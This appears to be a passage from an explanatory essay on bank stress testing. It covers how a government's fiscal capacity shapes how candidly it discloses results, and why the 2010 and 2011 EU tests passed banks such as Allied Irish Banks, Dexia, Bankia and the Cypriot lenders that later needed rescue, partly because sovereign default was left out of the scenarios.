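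Under "maximal disclosure," the government gives a good grade to all 60 strong banks and 20 of the weak ones. Investors believe that a bank with a good grade is 75% likely to be strong, so all the strong banks can borrow. Depositors run on the 20 weak banks that get a bad grade. Even this policy hides half the weak banks, because exposing them would cause more runs without adding any investment.

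Under limited disclosure, the government gives a higher grade to 70 banks, each with a 75% chance of being strong, and a lower grade to 30 banks, each with a 25% chance. No depositors run, but the seven or eight strong banks in the lower group do not invest.

The government's finances matter because it can stop the runs by guaranteeing deposits. Guaranteeing a weak bank costs 0.56 on average, which is the 0.7 by which its deposits exceed its assets times the 80% chance that its investment fails. The government pays with taxes, and taxes damage the economy by discouraging useful activity. If it spends Ψ in total, the damage is

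γ × Ψ²,

where γ, the tax-cost parameter, is low for a government with strong finances. Doubling the bill quadruples the damage.

The main result is that a government with a lower γ never discloses less than one with a higher γ, and sometimes discloses more. Maximal disclosure is worthwhile when the share of strong banks is above a threshold, and cheaper guarantees lower that threshold. Two governments with identical banks may therefore run different tests only because guarantees cost one of them less.

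### A simplified illustration

A simplified version with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. As before, 60 of 100 banks are strong. The government either names every weak bank or publishes nothing, and it guarantees either all the weak banks or none.

If the government publishes nothing, lending stays frozen and each of the 60 strong banks misses an investment worth 1, for a loss of 60. If it names the weak banks, the strong ones invest, but runs on the 40 weak banks cost 2 each, for a loss of 80. A guarantee prevents the runs and pays out 0.5 per weak bank, or 20. The payout itself only transfers money from taxpayers to depositors, but raising that money does damage of γ × 20², or 400γ, to the economy.

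| Tax-cost parameter γ | Publish nothing | Name weak banks, no guarantee | Name weak banks and guarantee them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

The government should name the weak banks and guarantee them at 0.05, but it should stay silent at 0.2, because the guarantee then does as much damage as the runs it prevents.

The full model also allows partial guarantees, which make disclosure slightly more attractive. At 0.2, the government could guarantee 20 of the 40 weak banks. The other 20 runs would cost 40 and the taxes would cost 0.2 × 10² = 20, so disclosure and silence would both cost 60.

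Sharing the bill helps more. If a second country with the same γ paid half, each would raise 10 and the combined damage would be 0.2 × (10² + 10²) = 40, low enough to make disclosure the better choice. In the World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from the success of US bank stress tests?* (2015), the same three economists point out that the US federal government can spend taxes raised in New York on a problem in California. During the financial crisis, the European Union could not pass part of the bill for a Spanish bank's deposits to German taxpayers.

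### The paradox of fiscal capacity

A government that discloses nothing still has a frozen credit market, and it may spend money to restart lending. The cheapest way is to guarantee or make new loans at the highest rate that strong banks will accept, but weak banks take these loans too. With the original model's numbers and 60% of banks strong, the government would get back about 1.48 on average for each loan of 1.8, so it would lose about 32 by lending to all 100 banks. With maximal disclosure, it would only have to guarantee the deposits of the 20 exposed banks, at an expected cost of about 11.

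Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that a government with weak finances may still choose the more expensive policy. This result, which they call the paradox of fiscal capacity, depends on the government not knowing beforehand how many banks are weak. A candid test could reveal far more weak banks than expected. The government would then have to let depositors run or guarantee all those banks, with the damage from taxes rising as the square of the bill. In the model, the economy loses 1.10 when depositors run on a weak bank, but only 0.38 when a strong bank cannot invest.

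A risk-averse government with little money may avoid that gamble by keeping the weak banks hidden and subsidising lending, while one with plenty of money can take it and on average spends less. Bailout spending alone would therefore be a poor measure of which government had the stronger finances.

The paradox can arise, but it is not a general rule. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues show it in a numerical example where the share of strong banks is equally likely to be low or high and the government is very averse to risk. In an appendix, they also find that their main result can reverse if the government can guarantee only new loans and not deposits. In that case, a rich government may publish little and pay to restart lending, while one with less money may expose more weak banks so that fewer qualify for the subsidy.

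### Whether a candid test needs public money

The law professor Kathryn Judge goes further and treats a backstop as close to a requirement. In *Stress Testing During Times of War*, she argues that regulators in a crisis will rationally hesitate to produce bad news about banks, let alone publish it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (2020), she adds that temporary government backstops may be critical to making crisis tests robust, relevant and public. She was writing about the Federal Reserve's 2020 test, which was its first of large banks during systemic distress since 2009 and which she thought had meaningful weaknesses.

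In the model, a government with no money at all should still publish the results if few enough banks are weak. If only 30 of the 100 banks in the illustration were weak, naming them would cause runs with losses of 60, while staying silent would cost 70 in lost investment.

Silence may also be dangerous, and a lack of money is a reason for it only if it keeps depositors calm. An earlier draft of *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria e Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2014) considers a crisis in which depositors might run on every bank. If such a run is likely and costly enough, a government with no money discloses everything, because that is the only way to save the strong banks. A government with some money can disclose less, leaving some weak banks indistinguishable from strong ones.

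Private capital could replace some of the public money. Suppose 30 of the 40 weak banks in the illustration could raise what they needed from investors before depositors ran. The government would then have to guarantee only the other ten, at a cost of 5, and the tax damage would be just 5 even at a γ of 0.2. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues largely rule this out by assuming that the government cannot make banks issue shares. They argue that forcing every bank to raise equity would only make strong banks subsidise weak ones.

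That argument is weaker once a test has identified the banks that need capital, as the American test did in 2009. How much weaker depends on the condition of those banks. A weak bank in the model has assets of 0.9 and deposits of 1.6, so most of the money raised from new shares would go to covering its deposits. The American firms that fell short were solvent, according to regulators, and had six months to raise capital. Depositors can withdraw their money in a day, so the backstop may have mattered mainly because it gave the firms time.

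Banks can also hold more capital before a crisis. *Fiscal distress and banking performance*, by Balfoussia, Dellas and Papageorgiou, models a government whose weak finances make its deposit guarantee doubtful. This normally makes its banks more likely to default. But if the regulator raises capital requirements by the right amount, fiscally weaker countries have safer banks than fiscally stronger ones. This remedy is of little use to a regulator that discovers the problem during a run.

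Another substitute is to impose losses on a bank's creditors. The model rules this out too, because its government must honour private contracts and all of a bank's existing creditors can run. Real banks also borrow through long-term bonds, whose owners cannot demand early repayment. If each weak bank in the illustration had bonds worth 0.5, the regulator could write them off and taxpayers would owe nothing. But investors might then refuse to buy other banks' bonds, or depositors might fear that they would be the next to take losses.

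Central-bank loans can stop a run by supplying cash, but they do not make up a shortfall in a bank's capital. If a central bank lent a weak bank in the model enough to repay its depositors, the central bank would take on much the same expected loss as the government would under a guarantee.

The euro area offers evidence of this limit, as ECB loans there helped keep weak banks open without making them sound. Acharya, Steffen and colleagues (2020), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, followed banks that still had too little capital at the end of 2009. Over the next three years, these banks borrowed more from the ECB than better-capitalised banks did. They were no more likely to default, probably because of that funding, but they lost more capital. They also cut lending to healthy firms and lent more to "zombie" firms, poor credit risks that pay less interest than the best borrowers in their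 industry. Their securities holdings, increasingly government bonds, grew by 5.5% of total assets, compared with 0.25% at better-capitalised banks.

Perhaps the most serious objection to a backstop is that banks will take more risks if they expect a rescue. The model cannot address this because it assumes that chance determines which banks are weak. In the illustration, if the guarantee led ten strong banks to gamble and become weak, the payout would rise from 20 to 25. At a γ of 0.05, the tax damage would rise from 20 to about 31, and the economy would also have ten fewer strong banks.

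Research on the size of this effect is mixed. According to Acharya and colleagues, many studies find that creditors watch banks less closely when they expect a bailout. Others find that a guarantee can make bankers more careful, because it makes their future profits more valuable, so they have more to lose. American capital injections steadied lending but also increased lending to riskier borrowers.

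Withholding public money does not solve the problem either. Acharya and colleagues find that banks left short of capital sought borrowers who would pay more interest within the same official risk class, which let them take more risk without having to hold more capital. The time limit that Judge favours may be a reasonable compromise. The US Capital Assistance Program closed after nine months, so a bank could not count on it in the next crisis, though it might still expect the government to create another.

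### What the American and European records can show

In the 2015 World Economic Forum article, the economists who developed the model called it "our explanation" for why the American test worked and the European ones did not. In the 2017 paper, they more cautiously present the contrast as one motivation for the theory. They suggest that European governments without a credible backstop would have found rigorous tests risky.

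The cautious version is better because the model was built to explain this contrast, so the contrast cannot also be used to test it. The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to money. The Federal Reserve could order its banks to raise capital, whereas CEBS was a committee of national supervisors, each of which might have wanted to protect its own banks. European disclosure was also somewhat less scant than the 2015 article implies when it says that individual results were not published. That was true of a test in 2009, but CEBS did publish results in 2010, and the complaint then was that the test covered too little, especially on government debt.

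Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also point to the ECB's 2014 review, which was much more rigorous and came after Europe had created rescue funds. The timing fits their theory, but the ECB was about to take over supervising the largest banks, so it had another reason to look for hidden losses.

Acharya and colleagues offer better evidence, because they compare countries within the euro area. Using data on all government aid to banks from 2007 to 2009, they found that banks in countries with weak public finances were at least as likely to get some help as banks elsewhere. But their governments tended to offer guarantees, which cost almost nothing at first, and to delay or avoid injecting capital. A troubled bank was about 30% more likely to receive capital when its government's revenue was higher by one percentage point of GDP. In a VoxEU column, they conclude that Europe needs a shared system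 of fiscal support.

These findings make it more plausible that public finances also affect how candidly governments test their banks. But Acharya and colleagues measured bailouts, not disclosure, and a government could be slow to inject capital yet still publish everything it knew about its banks.

The disagreement between Spain and Germany in 2010 fits the main result badly, because Spain wanted to publish stress test results even though Germany had the stronger public finances. The 2014 draft can explain this if Spain feared a run on its whole banking system and had too little money to stop one. But if weak public finances can lead a country either to withhold results or to publish them, testing the theory requires first establishing how close each country was to a general run.

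## The European tests of 2010 and 2011 and the banks that passed them

European supervisors ran their first joint stress test in 2009 and kept each bank's result secret, so investors learned almost nothing about any particular bank. National authorities tested 22 large cross-border banking groups, and CEBS added up the figures. On 1 October, CEBS (2009) announced that the groups could lose almost €400 billion over two years in a bad scenario, and that none would fall below a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%. It also said the exercise was not meant to show how much capital any one bank needed.

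By the spring of 2010, investors doubted whether Greece and some other countries could repay their debts, and therefore whether the banks that had lent to them were safe. In June, EU leaders decided to publish results for each bank in that year's test.

### The 2010 test

CEBS extended the test to 91 banks, which held 65% of the EU's banking assets. To pass, a bank needed a Tier 1 ratio of at least 6% at the end of 2011 in a hypothetical scenario with a second recession and a shock to government bonds. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) projected losses of €566 billion over two years. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. In the American test a year earlier, ten of the 19 firms had failed, with a combined shortfall of $74.6 billion.

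The projected losses were large, but the 91 banks were projected to earn about €508 billion before those losses. Their combined Tier 1 capital therefore fell by only 4% in the test, from €1,162 billion to €1,118 billion. Their combined Tier 1 ratio fell from 10.3% to 9.2%, mostly because risk-weighted assets rose.

The income projected in the 2010 test looks generous for a second recession. The banks had earned €270 billion in 2009, and under the adverse scenario they would still earn €251 billion in 2010 and €258 billion in 2011. CEBS explained that higher interest rates would let some banks charge borrowers more, and that many banks earned money outside Europe. In the 2011 test, the EBA projected income 28% below its recent level. The same fall from the 2009 figure would have reduced the banks' income in the 2010 test by another €119 billion over the two years, or about one percentage point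 of their combined capital ratio before tax.

State aid also improved the results. CEBS counted €169.6 billion of government capital in 34 of the banks, although its press release of the same day gave figures of €197 billion and 38 banks. CEBS estimated that government capital added 1.2 percentage points to the combined ratio and 11.1 points to the ratio of one bank. It was reasonable to count this capital, since it absorbs losses like any other, but a bank that passed might still have needed the state's support.

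CEBS's *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2010) contrasted European banks, which had already received public capital, with American banks at the time of the SCAP. This overstates the difference, because the US government already owned preferred shares in the American banks, although those shares did not count toward the common equity hurdle.

Of the 91 banks tested, 84 passed. If an investor had expected that pass rate, a pass could raise their confidence that a bank was sound by a factor of at most 91/84, or about 1.08. Such an investor who was 70% confident beforehand could end up no more than 76% confident.

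### Why a rarer recession did not make a harder test

European officials said their test was harsher than the American one. According to Financial Mirror, CEBS and the ECB believed their scenario would happen once in 20 years and the American one once in seven. The ECB's *Stress-testing banks in a crisis* (2010) gives similar probabilities for economic growth, roughly 5% in the European scenario and 15% in the American one, but gives the American fall in house prices a probability of about 10%.

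These odds measure how far each scenario departed from the forecasts of its day. In the European scenario, output was three percentage points below forecast over two years. Because the forecast was for a recovery, that meant EU output was flat in 2010 and fell by 0.4% in 2011, after an actual fall of 4.2% in 2009. A second recession so soon may well have been unlikely, but defaults depend on how weak the economy is, not on how far it falls short of forecasts. CEBS still projected loan losses of about €256 billion a year, more than the €206 billion of 2009.

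The scenario was especially mild for Ireland, whose economy grew by 1% in 2011 even in the adverse case. The ECB's guideline figures for banks raised the probability of default on Irish mortgages by only 3.6% of its 2009 level, compared with 26.5% for Greek mortgages. Irish defaults were already high in 2009, which may justify a smaller increase, but Irish property was one of the best-known weaknesses in European banking.

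The capital hurdle mattered more than how unlikely the scenario was. The Europeans adopted the American hurdle for Tier 1 capital but not the stricter one for common equity. CEBS explained that the EU had no agreed definition of core Tier 1, its nearest equivalent to common equity, so ratios would not have been comparable between countries. That was a real difficulty, but the decision left out the kind of hurdle that banks had failed to clear in the American test.

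Projected loss rates were also lower in Europe than in the American test. The American firms were projected to lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, while the European banks' projected losses averaged 4.4% on companies and 2.1% on households and small borrowers. The gap is wide, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the European ones also cover some securities and the banks lent to different customers.

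### National supervisors and the banks' own models

CEBS coordinated the 2010 test, but each national supervisor tested its own banks and confirmed their results. Most large cross-border banks estimated their losses with their own models. Supervisors generally applied the ECB's guideline figures to simpler banks. CEBS then compared the results and questioned the supervisors about them, partly at a meeting where national experts reviewed one another's work.

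A supervisor had little to gain from being the strictest in Europe, because failing a bank could embarrass the officials who had overseen it and leave their government with a bill, while a more lenient supervisor elsewhere could pass a similar bank. All 26 of the large cross-border banks passed, and the lowest ratio among them was 7.4%. The seven failures came from the other 65 banks. The large banks might have done better because their models were lenient or, equally, because they were stronger.

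The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, checked the figures more aggressively. According to its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), banks submitted their results three times, and some results changed materially. Some banks had assumed that when interest rates rose, they could charge customers more without a corresponding rise in their own borrowing costs. The EBA required banks to cap their net interest income in the adverse scenario at its 2010 level.

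But the EBA still relied on national authorities and the banks themselves to judge the quality of loans. Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 test began with an asset quality review to catch overvalued loans.

### The 2011 test

The EBA set the new hurdle at a core Tier 1 capital ratio of 5%. Core Tier 1 excludes most hybrids, which are securities that combine features of debt and equity. It was a better measure, but the new hurdle was not much higher for the average bank. The banks' Tier 1 capital was 17% larger than their core Tier 1 capital, so a core ratio of 5% corresponded to a Tier 1 ratio of about 5.9%. The new hurdle was tougher mainly for banks that relied heavily on hybrids.

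Twenty banks would have failed based on their capital at the end of 2010, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the EBA also counted about €50 billion of capital that banks had raised or firmly arranged by the end of April 2011, so only eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Sixteen banks passed with capital ratios between 5% and 6%.

The credit for new capital could greatly change a bank's result. Bank of Ireland's *Summary results of the 2011 EBA EU wide stress test* shows a ratio of 3.4% before counting €4.2 billion of new equity and 7.1% afterwards. Counting this capital was sensible, and the prospect of failing gave banks a reason to raise it before the results came out. But a third of the new capital came from governments, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011).

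The German bank Helaba withdrew late in the process after the EBA refused to count some of its capital, which left 90 banks in the published results. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Helaba would have failed had it stayed in. It also reports that national supervisors, who were responsible for acting on the failures, said the eight failed banks would have passed if the EBA had accepted later capital measures and certain reserves. Five of the eight were Spanish, and Spain's central bank said none of the five needed new capital, according to Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible* (2011).

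### A bank can pass and still run out of cash

Neither test examined liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its lenders want their money back. CEBS disclosed the omission in 2010. According to Financial Mirror, officials left liquidity out because they were studying it separately for new international rules.

In its 2011 scenario, the EBA raised banks' borrowing costs and assumed that banks could pass on no more than half of the increase to customers. But it kept each bank's mix of funding as it had been in 2010, so the test left out the possibility that creditors would refuse to lend to banks.

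The 2011 test covered the risk that banks would have to pay more interest on their borrowing, but not the risk that lenders would refuse to renew it. Suppose a bank has 40 of borrowing due this month. If lenders ask for one percentage point more interest, it costs the bank 0.4 a year. If they refuse to renew the loans, the bank may have to sell assets at low prices to repay them, which is how a run made the small bank in the earlier example insolvent.

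The second danger was easy to see. Wholesale and interbank lenders, who tend to withdraw their money sooner than ordinary depositors, supplied 42% of the tested banks' funding at the end of 2010. More than half of this had to be repaid within two years. In its report, the EBA itself expressed particular concern about such short-term borrowing, especially in foreign currencies.

### The banks that passed and needed rescue

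Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the test in July 2011 and ran into trouble that October. The European Commission defended the test, arguing that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011).

A stress test is supposed to estimate what happens when conditions deteriorate, so this defence holds only if later events were harsher than the scenario in a way that supervisors could not reasonably have included. The defence is stronger for some banks than for others.

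| Bank | Ratio under stress | Hurdle | Rescue | Public money | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | 6.5% (2010) | 6% | December 2010 | €20.8 billion in total | Capital |
| Bank of Ireland | 7.1% (2010) | 6% | 2011 | €4.7 billion in total | Capital and funding |
| Dexia | Above 10% (2011) | 5% | October 2011 | €9.5 billion, plus guarantees | Funding |
| Bankia | 5–6% (2011) | 5% | May 2012 | €22.4 billion in total | Capital |
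| Cyprus Popular Bank | 5–6% (2011) | 5% | June 2012; closed March 2013 | €1.8 billion | Capital |
| Bank of Cyprus | 6–7% (2011) | 5% | March 2013 | None; depositors paid | Capital |

(The totals for the two Irish banks and Bankia include money their governments had provided before the tests.)

#### Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed the European stress test in July 2010 with €352 million more capital than it needed. According to AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010), it started with Tier 1 capital of €8.5 billion. In the full scenario it would have earned €0.9 billion and lost €10.5 billion. Those amounts alone would have left its capital about €1 billion below zero, but the published ratio implies that it ended with about €4.8 billion.

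Most of the missing €5.8 billion was probably money AIB had not yet raised. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB passed on the assumption that it would raise the €7.4 billion its own regulator had demanded in March. The bank's risk-weighted assets also fell by 39% in the test, presumably because it planned to sell foreign businesses and move property loans to the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), a state agency that bought such loans at a discount.

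In July 2010, the Irish central bank said the test confirmed that the capital plans of Bank of Ireland and AIB were sufficient for the time being, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. Ten weeks later, the central bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion. It explained in a statement, reprinted by ForexLive (2010), that it had calculated AIB's needs from NAMA's discount on the first batch of loans, and that the discounts on later batches were larger. Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for help in November, and the state took control of AIB in December.

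The Commission's defence does not hold for AIB. Irish property prices kept falling after July, but the larger discounts mainly reflected the poor quality of loans the bank had made years earlier. An asset quality review before the test might have found this problem.

Bank of Ireland's pass is easier to defend. The bank had passed by €933 million, and in September the central bank still thought it had enough capital. Both banks then lost deposits as investors began to doubt the Irish state, which was guaranteeing the banks. Bank of Ireland needed more equity in 2011, after the Irish authorities tested it more harshly.

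Ireland's public auditor, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, estimates in *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* that by the end of 2021 the state had made a net gain of €1.4 billion on Bank of Ireland and a net loss of €13.1 billion on AIB. This suggests that Bank of Ireland's losses were smaller, but it does not show that the 2010 result was right, because the bank survived with state capital and guarantees.

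The 2010 test left out the most expensive Irish failure, Anglo Irish Bank, which the state had nationalised in 2009. CEBS needed to cover only half of each country's banking sector, and AIB and Bank of Ireland were enough to meet that requirement. The auditor puts the net cost of Anglo Irish and a smaller lender that merged with it at €37.3 billion.

#### Dexia

Dexia passed the 2011 test with a capital ratio under stress of more than twice the hurdle, and within three months it needed rescue. The bank held long-term loans to local governments and a large bond portfolio, and funded much of this with short-term borrowing. In the autumn of 2011 lenders cut back that funding. Because interest rates had fallen, Dexia also had to hand over cash as collateral on contracts it had used to protect itself against rising rates.

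In October, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion. Belgium, France and Luxembourg planned to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing. At the end of 2012, Belgium and France put in another €5.5 billion of capital.

Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner responsible for financial markets, said the problem was more one of liquidity than solvency. He was largely right, but he was also admitting that the test had left out the risk that mattered. Supervisors could have foreseen a funding squeeze, since Dexia had needed a state rescue after one in 2008.

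Dexia's capital ratio also made the bank look stronger than it was. Andrea Enria, the head of the EBA, told the European Parliament that Dexia, like many other banks, held government debt in an accounting category that did not require more capital when the debt lost value. Lenders who looked at market prices could see that the bank was weaker than it appeared in the published results.

#### Bankia

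Bankia combined seven Spanish savings banks with heavy exposure to property. Its parent group passed the 2011 test with a capital ratio between 5% and 6%. Five days after the results, Bankia sold €3.1 billion of shares to the public, many of them to small savers.

In May 2012 the Spanish government took control of Bankia. New managers restated the bank's 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of about €3 billion, and the group asked for €19 billion of new capital. Spain's return to recession after the test increased the losses, but many of the loans had been bad for some time and Bankia had overvalued them, so the recession is a weak defence of the test here too.

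Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the documents for the share sale contained serious inaccuracies, and small investors got their money back. But in 2020 a criminal court acquitted the bank's former chairman and the other defendants of fraud. A stress test that takes inaccurate loan values from a bank's accounts will be wrong whether or not the bank committed fraud.

The EBA had at least identified Bankia's group as one of the 16 weakest banks that passed, and it wanted such banks to strengthen their capital if they also held a lot of debt issued by troubled governments.

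#### The Cypriot banks

Marfin Popular Bank, later renamed Cyprus Popular Bank, was another of the 16. Its ratio would have been below 4% without the credit for capital raised by April. Bank of Cyprus did slightly better. By the EBA's figures, the two banks together held about €6 billion of Greek government debt, equal to nearly a third of Cyprus's annual output.

In early 2012 Greece's private creditors had to accept new bonds worth far less than their old ones. The Cypriot state put €1.8 billion into Cyprus Popular Bank that June and then needed help itself. In March 2013 Cyprus closed the bank in return for a €10 billion loan from the euro area and the International Monetary Fund. Depositors there lost most of their money above the insured limit of €100,000. Bank of Cyprus survived by turning 47.5% of its uninsured deposits into shares.

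Of these cases, the Cypriot banks fit the Commission's defence best, because the losses on Greek bonds were far larger than anything in the 2011 scenario. But loans to Greek and Cypriot customers also went bad, and investors were already worried about a Greek default when the EBA published its results. The EBA had left a default out of the scenario, in line with the EU's commitment to prevent one.

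## Leaving sovereign default out of the European scenarios

Every European supervisor knew about the risk from the Greek bonds that did so much damage to the two Cypriot banks. Both tests still treated government debt leniently, partly because of how banks recorded it in their accounts and partly because EU governments had promised that no member state would default.

### Why banks held so much government debt

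At the end of 2010, the banks in the 2011 test held about €1.8 trillion of EU government debt, a little under a fifth of the total outstanding, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Their own governments had issued about 60% of their holdings.

Government bonds are usually easy to sell, and the ECB accepts them as collateral for loans. EU rules also let banks treat an EU government's debt as riskless if it is in that government's own currency. A bank aiming for a capital ratio of 10% therefore needed €10 of capital to hold €100 of ordinary business loans, but none to hold €100 of Greek bonds.

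When those bonds fell in price, the effect on the bank's capital depended on where it recorded them. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 owns bonds worth 20, and their price drops by 10%. If the bonds are in the trading book, which is valued at market prices, the bank's capital falls to 3. If they are in the banking book and the bank means to keep them until they mature, its capital stays at 5. Bonds in Dexia's category, "available for sale", appeared in the accounts at market prices, but many countries did not make banks deduct the losses from their regulatory capital.

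### Losses on one book only

For the 2010 test, the ECB assumed that government bond yields would rise and calculated how far bond prices would fall. In the scenario, the yield on five-year Greek bonds rises from 5% at the end of 2009 to almost 14% two years later. A bond that pays 5% a year and has three years left must fall to about 79% of its face value to yield 14%. CEBS applied a similar price cut, or haircut, of 23.1% to Greek bonds. The haircut was 12% for Spanish bonds and 4.7% for German ones.

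Banks applied these haircuts only to their trading books, which lost €38.9 billion as a result. The scenario's shock to government debt cost the banks another €28 billion indirectly, because it made borrowing more expensive for firms and households and more of them defaulted.

CEBS explained that applying haircuts to bonds held to maturity would have required it to assume a default, which it had not done. Leaving out default looked safe because euro-area governments had just set up the European Financial Stability Facility, a rescue fund that could lend up to €440 billion to members in trouble.

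*The EU Stress Test and Sovereign Debt Exposures* (2010), an OECD working paper by the economists Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Patrick Slovik, found that banks kept about 83% of their EU government debt in the banking book, where the test did not apply its haircuts. Applying the same haircuts there would have cost the banks another €139 billion, or 12% of their Tier 1 capital.

Subtracting that sum from the capital left at the end of the test lowers the combined Tier 1 ratio from 9.2% to about 8.1%, still well above the 6% hurdle. But the losses would not have fallen evenly. The table applies each country's haircut to its banks' holdings of their own government's debt, and assumes that banks in every country kept the EU average of 17% in the trading book.

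| Banks in | Home government's debt, as a share of Tier 1 capital | Haircut | Capital lost, trading book only | Capital lost, both books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 226% | 23.1% | 9% | 52% |
| Spain | 113% | 12.0% | 2% | 14% |
| Italy | 157% | 7.4% | 2% | 12% |
| Portugal | 69% | 14.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Ireland | 26% | 12.8% | 1% | 3% |

A Greek bank that started with the average Tier 1 ratio of 10.3% would still have 9.4% after sovereign losses on its trading book alone. Sovereign losses on both its trading and banking books would leave it with 4.9%, a clear fail even before any losses from the recession. Leaving out sovereign default hardly mattered for Irish banks, which failed because of their property loans.

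The larger figure may not be the right one. If a government pays its debts and the bank never has to sell its bonds, their price recovers. Blundell-Wignall and Slovik agreed that a default before the end of 2011 was very unlikely, because the rescue money could cover the borrowing needs of all five countries in the table. But they pointed out that a failing bank has to sell its bonds at the market price, so its creditors care about that price even if the government always pays. Silicon Valley Bank failed in this way in 2023, when its depositors fled after it sold bonds at a loss, although hardly anyone doubted that the US government would honour its debts.

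Blundell-Wignall and Slovik also objected that many bonds would mature after the rescue money ran out. Investors could not rule out a default in those later years, even if they ruled one out for the next two.

### The 2011 rule

The EBA extended the 2011 test to the banking book. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2011), published in March, required banks to treat government bonds there, including those available for sale, like loans instead of valuing them at market prices. Banks estimated the chance of a default and the share of the money they would then lose, multiplied the two, and set aside the result as a provision.

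Some banks chose very low figures when they were allowed to set their own. In June, the EBA said it had issued new guidance to correct "inconsistencies and excessive optimism" (statement reprinted by ForexLive, 2011). Banks now had to assume that rating agencies downgraded every government rated below AAA, by two notches if its rating was A− or better and by four if it was lower. They then used the probability of default for the new rating and assumed they would lose 40% in a default. The guidance limited the downgrades so that no government defaulted.

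For the lowest rating short of default, which is roughly where a four-notch downgrade left Greece, the European Banking Authority put the probability of default at 36.15%. The provision on a bond of 100 was therefore

0.3615 × 0.40 × 100 = 14.5,

which it rounded to 15. This is an average of two outcomes, and neither of them costs the bank 15. Either the government pays and the bank loses nothing, or it defaults and the bank loses 40. Averages like this are a sensible basis for ordinary provisions. A stress test, though, is meant to show what happens in the bad case.

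The 2011 rule also produced surprisingly small losses. Provisions on government debt came to €11.5 billion and trading losses on it to €10.5 billion. The total of €22 billion was little more than half of what the 2010 test had found in the trading book alone. (The 2011 test did also raise banks' borrowing costs.)

In March 2012, Greece's private creditors exchanged their bonds for new bonds and short-term notes with a face value 53.5% lower. The loss at market prices was larger because most of the new bonds paid little interest for decades.

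| Loss on €100 of Greek bonds | |
|---|---|
| 2010 test, banking book | €0 |
| 2010 test, trading book | €23 |
| 2011 test, banking book | about €15 |
| A default, at the 2011 test's own loss rate | €40 |
| 2012 exchange, face value | €53.50 |
| 2012 exchange, market prices | roughly €75 |

The two Cypriot banks held €6 billion of Greek debt. A 15% provision on that debt would have been €0.9 billion, while a 53.5% loss was €3.2 billion. The €2.3 billion difference is more than the €1.8 billion that the Cypriot state put into Cyprus Popular Bank.

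### Why officials would not model a default

An official body that models a government's default may make one more likely by raising the government's borrowing costs. Investors know that supervisors talk to finance ministries, and could take the scenario as a sign that default is more likely than they had thought. If lenders think there is a 2% chance each year of losing half their money, they need about one percentage point of extra interest to break even. If the scenario raises their estimate to 10%, they need about five. A government that has to renew debts worth 30% of national output that year would then pay an extra 1.2% of output in interest, and more the next year as other debts fell due.

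Events in the autumn of 2010 gave officials some reason for this fear. In October, the French and German leaders proposed at Deauville that private bondholders should share the cost of future rescues. Irish and Greek bond yields rose over the following weeks, and Ireland asked for help in November. But Ireland's bank losses were also growing, so it is hard to say how much the proposal contributed.

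A default scenario would also have contradicted EU policy. Euro-area governments were lending to Greece on the understanding that it would repay all its creditors. An EU agency could hardly publish a list of the banks that would fail if Greece defaulted, especially when the same governments would have to rescue those banks.

Supervisors could have softened this dilemma in at least two ways. They could have run the scenario in private and ordered exposed banks to raise capital. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that confidential results let supervisors try harsher scenarios without alarming the public. But a private test would have reassured nobody, and with so many national authorities involved, it might well have leaked. Supervisors could also have applied a large, fixed loss to every government's bonds in every test, so that investors would have had no reason to read anything into its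 use on Greek bonds.

The case for leaving out a default also weakened as the crisis went on. Members of the European Parliament were already criticising the omission in May 2011, according to Agence Europe's *EBA stress tests criticised* (2011). By July, many Greek bonds were trading at around half their face value, so an official default scenario would have revealed little that investors did not already suspect. When the EBA presented the results, it conceded that its scenario reflected the risks of December 2010 and that the sovereign debt situation had since "moved on". Six days later, euro-area leaders agreed a plan under which private creditors would lose about a fifth of the value of their Greek bonds.

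Investors knew that officials would have left out a sovereign default however likely it was, so they could not treat the omission as a sign that default was unlikely. Because the scenarios did not include a default, a pass was not direct evidence that a bank would survive one.

### Letting analysts run the missing scenario

Supervisors left default out of the scenarios but published each bank's government bond holdings, so that anyone who feared a default could work out the losses. In September, CEBS (2010) said that this transparency "efficiently complemented" a scenario without a default. The EBA went further in 2011 and published holdings by country, maturity and accounting category, along with related derivatives. Even Helaba, the bank that withdrew from the test, released a table of this kind, *Results of the 2011 EU wide stress test exposures to sovereigns*.

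In Blackwell's sense, results published with the banks' holdings of government debt are at least as informative as the results alone, and here they were clearly more informative. An analyst could see, for example, that most of the direct damage from a Greek default would fall on Greek banks. By the EBA's figures, they held 67% of the tested banks' €98.2 billion of Greek government debt. A 50% loss on that debt would have cost the other banks about €16 billion in total, less than 2% of the sample's €1 trillion of core capital. Italian and Spanish government debt was a much greater danger. The banks held about €551 billion of it, so a loss of only 20% would have cost them €110 billion.

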